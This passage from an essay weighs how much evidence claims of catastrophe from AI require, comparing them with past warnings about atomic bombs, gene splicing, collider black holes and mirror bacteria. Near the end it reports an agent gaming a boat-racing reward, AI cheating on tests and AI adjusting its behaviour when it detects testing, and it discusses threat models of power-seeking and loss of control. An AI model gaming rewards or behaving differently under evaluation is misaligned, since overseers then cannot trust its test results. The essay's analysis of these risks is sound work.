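Dai also thought his position was less bold than it sounded, because the end of the world was not his main worry. He was more afraid that humanity would survive but that values like his would shape only a small part of the future. This outcome has precedents, since many groups in history have seen the world turn out badly by their own values, and so his claim is weaker than the one Ngo attributed to him.

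He then compared Ngo to an imaginary person speaking before the nuclear age, though he admitted the comparison might be uncharitable. This person gives a low prior to nuclear weapons greatly increasing the risk of global devastation, because such a danger would be unprecedented and because nobody wants devastation, so everyone will work to prevent it. The only argument they find strong enough to overcome this prior is that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, so they propose building only bombs that definitely can't.

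The analogy fits the conditional claim well. Misalignment corresponds to igniting the atmosphere, a disaster that no government would have intended. Intent-aligned AI corresponds to a bomb that explodes only when and where its owners choose. The world built such bombs, and they were still extremely dangerous because of what their owners might do with them or be drawn into doing.

Nuclear weapons increased the risk of global devastation, so a low prior on that increase would have misled people. Those who thought the devastation itself improbable have been right so far, though perhaps only by luck. Dai's imaginary speaker was talking about the risk, so the analogy succeeds on that point.

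Dai's example of the nuclear bomb is less successful as an argument for a high starting probability. By 1939 physicists knew how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Someone who had started at 1% could have read the physics and changed their mind. A low prior does little harm if strong evidence is available and people look at it, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Dai also chose his example knowing how it turned out, and a nuclear bomb is designed to destroy things, unlike most AI.

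### What survivors can see

Every record used so far was compiled by people who are still here. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in a planet's past, and a probability Q of leaving nobody to study the record if it did. Among the planets that still have observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

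(P − PQ) / (1 − PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance (P) of striking each of 100 planets, and a 90% chance (Q) of leaving no observers on a planet it strikes, we would expect it to strike 50 planets and leave 45 of them without observers. Only five of the 55 planets still inhabited would have the catastrophe in their past, so their inhabitants would estimate its probability at about 9% instead of 50%. If Q were 100%, no inhabited planet would have the catastrophe in its past, whatever the value of P.

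The paper was about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but its reasoning seems to apply to inventions too. Anyone alive to look back on a hundred technologies would find that none had wiped out humanity, even if their ancestors had been extremely lucky to survive them.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that humanity's survival is evidence that its technologies were fairly safe, even though no one would have lived to observe the alternative. In the story, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to notice any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because fifty misses are far more probable if the marksmen meant to miss. Humanity's survival is likewise more probable if its technologies were fairly safe. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*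 (2024), also rejected the claim that estimates of risk are biased because no one is left to observe the histories in which humanity died out.

The firing squad comparison seems to fit technologies better than it fits ancient asteroids. People alive in 1945 could have asked how likely they were to reach old age without a nuclear war, and those who did reach it learned something about the danger. But philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

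Even on Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom's view, survivorship bias only removes a reason to think a technology safe, without adding a reason to think it dangerous. Someone who discards the record entirely returns to their earlier belief. Under Laplace's rule that would be 50%, a figure that reflects a lack of evidence. The effect also matters much less for smaller catastrophes, because if a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would know about it.

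### The most influential people ever

Counting people instead of technologies gives a far lower starting probability. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. It measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be yet to come. Someone who knew nothing else about their place in history would then have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would still be one in a hundred million.

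Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. MacAskill estimated that a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. He did not see how informal arguments about AI or other new dangers could be millions of times stronger than that.

MacAskill also found the claim "fishy", because faulty reasoning often leads people to conclude that they live at the most important moment in history. He illustrates the same problem as Laplace's white ball with a pack of cards dealt in perfect order, which should make onlookers suspect that nobody shuffled it. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he supposed that one century in a hundred would seem decisive to the people living in it even though it was not. The founding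 of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars could all have seemed decisive at the time. The feeling of living at a decisive time would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

The unique-danger claim is much weaker than the one MacAskill was attacking, because it ranks AI only against existing technologies. A worse invention in the year 3000 would not make it false. MacAskill thought that people today have more influence than anyone before them, because knowledge and opportunities have grown. That is an argument from a trend, much like Dai's. MacAskill's tiny prior applies with more force to the claim Ngo described, that AI will decide humanity's whole future whatever anyone does.

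Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about threats to human survival, replied that MacAskill should not have spread the probability evenly over all future centuries. Extinction, like any other event that settles the future for good, can happen only once, so it is more likely to come early. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of bringing such an event if none has happened yet. The chance that it comes in the first century is 1%, in the hundredth about 0.4%, and in the thousandth less than one in a million. People who know that they live early in a possibly very long history should therefore give their own century more than an equal share of the probability.

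In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objected that MacAskill had built a vast future into the claim itself. Most people who call this an unusually important time do so because they think humanity might soon die out, leaving no trillion trillion descendants. Suppose the 7.7 billion people now alive have a one in ten chance of being humanity's final generation. If they are, a random member of that generation has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among its million most influential people. Multiplying by 10% gives about 1 in 77,000, even if longer futures add nothing to the probability. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lower figure.

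The average of 1/N, where N is the size of the future population, can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. The average population comes mostly from a few enormous possible futures, while the average chance of being among the most influential people comes mostly from a short one. One in 77,000 is still small, partly because the claim picks out a million individuals. Mogensen also noted that, by MacAskill's own method, his belief that people now are more influential than all their predecessors should start out improbable. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill accepted that belief because of evidence about the growth of knowledge, which shows that fairly ordinary evidence can overcome such priors.

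In *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defended the claim that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution this century. He accepted that the claim needs good support, but argued that the present is already strange, even leaving AI aside. The world economy has grown much faster in the last two centuries than in the thousands of years before. Elsewhere in the same series, he calculated that if it kept growing at about 2% a year for another 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. The present rate of growth must therefore be a brief exception in a long history.

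Karnofsky also drew on work by Tom Davidson, who extended Laplace's rule to attempts at building AGI. Davidson treated the effort since 1956 as a series of failures and estimated the chance of success in the years ahead, without considering how close AI seemed to be. He got starting probabilities of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which show that an unprecedented change doesn't have to start at one in a million. The unique-danger claim also depends on how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe once it arrives. If a technology has a 20% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the prior for catastrophe is 2%. Karnofsky's argument concerns only the chance of arrival.

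### No reference class

Some people on opposite sides of the AI debate think that nobody can find a suitable reference class for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as so unlike anything in the past that no record can give it a probability. They think people can't learn from extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has one obviously correct class. A suitable class is easier to find for coin tosses than for car accidents, harder still for political crises, and hardest for extinction by AI.

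Christiano agreed in a lecture in November 2026. He said no quantitative model or reference class could show whether the chance of an AI takeover was 10% or 50%, so any number was someone's subjective opinion. He himself thought the risk was high. He compared it to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he thought they should probably slow down now.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, object to governments relying on such probability estimates, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from publishing a model owes the company an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch does not count as an explanation. In their 2025 essay, they recommended measures that would help whatever the probability, such as protecting whistleblowers and funding research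 on risks.

That is a sensible way to choose among cheap measures, but expensive ones still require judging the odds. Under Kaplow's rule, a government acts as if the danger were above some level if it stops companies, and below that level if it lets them continue. Christiano admits that his figure is a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no better-founded one. They differ mainly over what a government should do when it cannot justify any number.

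Narayanan and Kapoor's two positions are also in some tension. If AI is a normal technology, then earlier technologies are a reference class for it. They reply, in effect, that history can give qualitative lessons without giving percentages. But a lesson such as "expect slow change and familiar harms" lowers the probability of sudden, unfamiliar harms, even if nobody states a number.

The argument that AI has no reference class is strongest for AI that escapes human control, which is also the danger Christiano was describing. With intent-aligned AI, part of the danger comes from people with bad aims using a powerful new tool. That has many precedents, because armies, dictators and terrorists have been acquiring new tools for centuries.

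## Earlier claims of unprecedented danger and how they were settled

People who can't agree on which old technologies resemble AI can look at old warnings instead. Scientists have warned several times that well-meant work might cause a new kind of catastrophe, and somebody had to decide whether to go ahead. We have good records of who raised the alarm, who had to answer it and what evidence people accepted in four of these disputes, which were about the atomic bomb, gene splicing, a particle collider and mirror-image bacteria. We can't tell from four hand-picked cases how often such warnings come true, but we can get some idea of what kind of evidence settles such disputes.

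### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might destroy the world by accident. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts that he thought the heat of the explosion might fuse hydrogen nuclei in air and water. That would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed this at once. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, took it more seriously. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance", he said, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

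The atomic bomb project was secret, so only the people building the bomb could assess whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski studied the question before the first test in July 1945. In 1946, they and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in full.

They worried mainly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and yields more energy than oxygen. Suppose a bomb heats a region of air until its nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The reactions release energy, which the new particles share with the nuclei around them. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and hot electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore calculated a "safety factor":

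safety factor = rate of energy loss to radiation / rate of energy gain from nuclear reactions

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out.

Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For instance, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a reaction practically every time two nuclei touched. Their figure was about 16 times the highest measured for neutrons hitting nitrogen. Even so, the safety factor fell no lower than about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air that much, a bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium without wasting any energy. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In such a large mass of hot air, the electrons would lose extra energy by colliding with light.

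The margin of 1.6 already allowed for all the pessimistic assumptions. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. They also pointed out that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

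Governments have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests without igniting the atmosphere. The question was unusually easy to settle because it concerned one physical process, the reaction of nitrogen, which doesn't depend on who uses the bomb. The answer did not address the danger in Dai's analogy, which is that governments own bombs that work as intended.

### Gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other scientists had found an easy way to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments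 that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

The letter acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. By Ngo's standard the case was weak, since there was hardly any data. But some signatories wanted to do the experiments themselves, which made it hard to accuse them of exaggerating for their own benefit, and researchers generally went along with the pause.

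The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace it with graded containment, which required more barriers the more dangerous an experiment might be. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological barriers were strains of bacteria so weak that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the researchers it funded.

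Containment let researchers collect the evidence that the 1974 letter lacked. In one experiment, government scientists gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, both by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected. Infectious disease specialists concluded that a few added genes would be very unlikely to make the laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause an epidemic, because it lacked so many of the traits a germ needs. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules in stages from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

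James Watson, who had signed the letter, later became one of the harshest critics of the rules. He was probably right that the first restrictions were stricter than the danger justified. But nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out was worth a few months' delay.

The evidence that reassured people about genetic engineering concerned accidents. Experiments such as feeding altered bacteria to mice could not show whether a government would use the technology to make weapons. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting had left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

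### Black holes under Geneva

The Large Hadron Collider, built by the European physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. The collisions might make microscopic black holes if, as some theories propose, space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at very short distances. Critics feared that one of these black holes would grow until it swallowed the Earth. Two of them sued in a federal court in Hawaii, which dismissed the case in 2008 without deciding the physics. CERN had meanwhile asked physicists to review the danger, so the builder in effect accepted the burden of proof and also chose who would judge its case.

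The basic reply to fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, and all of these bodies are still here. Many of these particles have far more energy than the LHC can produce. But this reply was incomplete, because a cosmic ray strikes a particle that is more or less at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth in a fraction of a second. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a black hole created there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

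*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) closed the gap with three arguments, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) summarised. The first is that several physical theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate almost immediately.

The second argument assumes that black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would then have been making stable black holes for billions of years, and any with an electric charge would have slowed down inside the Earth and stayed there. Since the Earth has survived, only black holes that lose their charge quickly could be dangerous. But a black hole that can lose its charge can probably also evaporate.

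The third argument applies even if black holes are stable and neutral. If the extra dimensions matter only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. If they matter at longer distances, a black hole might consume the Earth quickly. But black holes created by cosmic rays would then also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them despite their speed. Astronomers observe such stars that have lasted far too long for this to be happening.

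Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". Physicists began high-energy collisions at the LHC in 2010 and used them to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. They have not seen the collisions produce a black hole.

### When the calculation may be wrong

At a conference in Oxford, Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, or one in ten thousand trillion trillion trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when a calculated risk is that small, the chance that the calculation is wrong is much larger than the risk.

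Ord and his colleagues had put the objection into a formula. A safety study gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that people need also covers the case where the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a study puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the study's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure. Lowering that figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the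 risk comes from the possible flaw.

One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. One analysis of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Physicists also make serious mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one kind of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error that large would have used up the ignition argument's safety factor of 1.6 if other parts of the argument had not overstated the danger.

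Ord and colleagues also describe a flawed safety argument from the history of colliders. Before an American collider started up in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance it would create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored survivorship bias, which Bostrom and others later discussed in *Anthropic Shadow*. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, the bound fell to less than one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was correct even though their argument was flawed.

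That outcome is common, which makes the probability of disaster given a flawed argument the hardest term in the formula to estimate. If an argument turns out to be worthless, people are left with their prior estimate of the danger. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified a figure that low, and that CERN's safety report should not be the last word. A physicist could answer that 0.15% is absurdly high, since several speculative claims would all have to be true for the Earth to be in danger, and the formula can't be used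 to settle that disagreement.

Making one argument more precise adds almost nothing to a safety case, but adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can greatly reduce the chance that the case is wrong. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments were partly independent, since the third would hold even if physicists were wrong about black hole evaporation.

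Ord and colleagues argued that the formula doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove beyond all possible error that dropping it won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism, they reasoned, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety studies at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million.

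The formula matters much less when the estimated risk is substantial. If a sound argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed can hardly change the figure. Estimates near certainty have to come down, just as tiny ones have to go up, because the argument behind them may be flawed. An argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone therefore deserves the same suspicion as Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰.

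### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some scientists wanted to and used to think it would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a closed system that would not interact with the rest of nature. Scientists had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

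In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Most of the group had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had regarded making the bacteria as a long-term goal.

They argue that a mirror bacterium could not easily digest most natural sugars and proteins but might live on nutrients that have no handedness, since *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, recognising many by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and they often failed to trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply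 unchecked in people, animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.

Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and said only that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. But they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to reassure people. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Safeguards can fail through accidents or evolution, and somebody else could deliberately remove them.

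Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, replied in *Nature* that this was far too early (Zhu, 2025). His group had spent nearly four years making a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and had been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, and nobody knew how to assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu proposed waiting until somebody had assembled an ordinary cell before bringing in rules against harmful mirror organisms. He also doubted that a mirror bacterium would be invisible to the immune system, because some of the sugars on its surface would be less consistently reversed than its proteins.

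Zhu said that it would likewise have been premature to ban gene cloning long before it gave patients insulin. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because scientists did stop some gene cloning for a few months in 1974 and human insulin still arrived. It better supports his case against restrictions that last for decades or that cover the mirror molecules now being developed as drugs. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on most research into such molecules.

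Other objections are about the biology. At a meeting organised by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2025, experts said that reversed molecules might make a bacterium worse at causing disease as well as harder to detect. The notes, *Mirror life* (2025), record that nobody knew how the two effects would balance. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) noted that the anthrax bacterium has an outer capsule made of right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies. The immune system is therefore not entirely defenceless, but they doubted that this response would be enough and concluded that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

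A modelling study suggests that mirror microbes would struggle to find food in the wild, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*. *Microbial Primer* gives some reason to doubt that a lack of food would stop them. Ordinary *E. coli* can use a surprising number of right-handed amino acids, so its mirror version could presumably use the left-handed ones found throughout nature.

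None of these objections provides the compelling reassurance that the 2024 warning asked for, and it is hard to see what could. The experts at the UK meeting thought people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. Researchers can test mirror proteins on immune cells without building a bacterium, but a reassuring result for one protein would not rule out the many other ways the organism could cause harm.

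Governments have mostly sided with those who warned of the danger. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a worldwide moratorium. On July 20 the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. The policy does not stop privately funded work, because the US Government said that would need further legislation. It also does not ban purely computational research unless certain foreign institutions or people are involved.

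No binding global ban exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written after a September 2026 meeting of scientists in Singapore. Scientists also disagree about where a ban should begin. Some want to prohibit mirror ribosomes, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), while Zhu expects them to speed up drug discovery. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have assembled non-living chemicals into a synthetic cell that can copy its DNA, grow and divide for a few generations. Zhu's checkpoint may therefore be closer than he expected, although the cell isn't fully alive or made of mirror molecules.

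Kaplow's rule explains why such uncertain evidence was enough here. Mirror molecules are useful, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria, so the Loss from banning the bacteria would be tiny compared with the Gain. The same evidence would have been a much weaker reason to give up something like electricity.

### Counting false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to check this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts on regulation, and judged that only four were in fact false alarms.

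One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in people. Most of the other cases were real hazards, open questions, warnings that had never led to regulation, or choices between risks.

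Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt by Hansen and colleagues but rejected the result, arguing that they had used questionable criteria and labelled many very uncertain risks "real". The number of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined. If a case counts as one only after somebody has shown that the thing is safe, there will be few, because safety is hard to show.

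The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, describes hazards that governments acted on long after someone had warned of them, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

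Neither collection shows how likely a new warning is to be right. The agency mostly chose hazards already known to be harmful, which left out most warnings that came to nothing. Hansen and colleagues started from complaints about false alarms, and people tend to complain about warnings important enough for somebody to act on. If scientists gave 1,000 warnings over a century, 900 came to nothing, and people remembered only 50 of those 900, both collections could be accurate and still miss 850 false alarms. Finding four false alarms in 88 cases therefore doesn't mean that only 5% of all warnings are false.

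Precaution can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show whether it was necessary. If nobody ever makes a mirror bacterium, nobody will find out whether the 38 scientists were right. Most of the hazards in both collections are like asbestos, which did its damage over decades while people counted the victims, whereas a claim about the end of civilisation needs a different kind of evidence.

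### Which of these methods would work for AI

Physicists could answer the warnings about the atmosphere and the LHC because each one described a specific process governed by well-tested laws. For the LHC, they also had billions of years of natural collisions to compare with. No theory predicts what a more capable AI system will do the way physics predicts how fast hot electrons lose energy, and there is no natural record of superhuman AI systems to compare with.

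In reply to a similar point, Price said that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who feared for *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and people often have to rely on experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to act on imperfect evidence about AI, but a rough judgement can't settle a dispute the way the survival of white dwarfs did.

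Gene splicing is the closest precedent for AI. Biologists started with weakened organisms behind strong barriers and relaxed the rules as results came in. AI developers can similarly test a system in a restricted setting before loosening the restrictions. The method worked for biologists partly because a result for one strain of *E. coli* remained true for that strain. A test of one AI model is less informative about the next, which may be able to do things the earlier one could not.

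Pausing was also easier for the biologists. A small research community agreed to wait a few months, and most people thought they had little to lose. Nobody working on mirror bacteria was close to making one in 2024. AI companies are already selling products and competing with each other, and OpenAI said its own pause in 2026 put it at a disadvantage. People who expect large benefits from AI would also see far more to lose in stopping than anyone saw in doing without mirror bacteria.

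The conditional claim is even harder to settle by these methods. The evidence about the air, the altered bacteria and the black holes concerned accidents, and an energy balance cannot predict what the operator of an obedient AI system will want. Deliberate misuse was a central part of the danger described in only one of the four warnings, the one about mirror life, and Adamala and colleagues gave it as one reason never to make the bacterium.

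## What counts as enough support for the claim

Since physics can't settle claims about superhuman AI, people who argue about it have proposed other tests: stating every premise, surviving hostile criticism, producing a formal model, making successful predictions, demonstrating the danger in a real system and persuading forecasters. Passing or failing any one of these tests doesn't prove whether a claim is true.

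### Premises, critics and models

Stating the premises is the least demanding test, but Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews relied on at least one unstated premise. The guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Disagreements about extinction were mainly over forecasts and causal claims, so listeners sometimes had to guess the premise in dispute.

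When people state their premises, it is easier to see where evidence would help, as the views of two of the guests show. The AI scientist Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from hostile AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. They agree that extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI can do now. Evidence would help with the points on which they disagree, which are how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Clear premises also make it easier to catch a confused idea like metatheology, although an idea can be clear and still be false.

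*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) breaks the case for fearing misaligned AI into four steps: AI capable enough to threaten humanity arrives fairly soon, some of it develops goals that conflict with people's, some of that AI seeks power, and humanity permanently loses control. This let Hadshar look for evidence on the middle steps separately. Anyone defending the conditional claim would have to replace the step about conflicting goals with another.

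Ngo's rule that credence should rise with scrutiny works best if scrutiny changes minds. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Months of structured discussion brought the two groups hardly any closer.

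Raising someone's probability estimate from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and surviving a few months of criticism is much weaker evidence than that. An argument can therefore survive scrutiny without persuading its critics. Its survival shows that they found no fatal flaw, but not that the argument is right.

In 2023 Cowen complained that people had worried about AI for some twenty years without producing a mathematical model of how it would end the world, while climate scientists had produced many models of warming. To build a model, researchers must state their assumptions, and they can then see exactly what follows from them. But researchers trust climate models largely because they have checked them against temperature records, and no equivalent records exist for superhuman AI.

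Hadshar cites formal proofs that support expecting some AI systems to seek power. Such proofs pass Cowen's test for what they cover, but they can't show that real systems fit their assumptions. An optimist could equally build a model in which everything ends well. Demanding a model also favours dangers that are easy to put into equations. Political disasters are rarely easy to model, and much of the conditional claim concerns what people would do with obedient AI.

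### Predictions and demonstrations

A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that the theory's opponents expected something else. If people who fear AI gave a 90% chance that AI systems would learn to cheat on tests, and sceptics gave it 45%, then discovering cheating doubles the odds of the first group's theory relative to the sceptics'. The same discovery would be much stronger evidence against sceptics who had said that cheating would never happen.

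Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. This consistency gives Christiano's view some support, since he did not have to invent a new theory to fit each new finding. But much of what he describes has not happened yet, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

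Sceptical forecasters have also made mistakes. In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and experts expected it around 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. This error is a good reason to distrust the forecasters' predictions of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of whether fast improvement would end in disaster.

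Demonstrations are harder to dismiss, because a sceptic can examine what the system did. In 2023 Hadshar found plenty of examples of AI exploiting badly specified goals. OpenAI had trained an agent on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race, because it scored more points that way. But Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. One of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed thought the sceptics' best objection was that the evidence was mostly speculative, which made it "easier to spoof", and that if they accepted such evidence they would have to believe many other alarming claims too.

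A small, harmless demonstration, such as a boat going in circles, leaves open whether the problem grows with the system. Reassuring results are weaker support if the system behaves differently during tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit.

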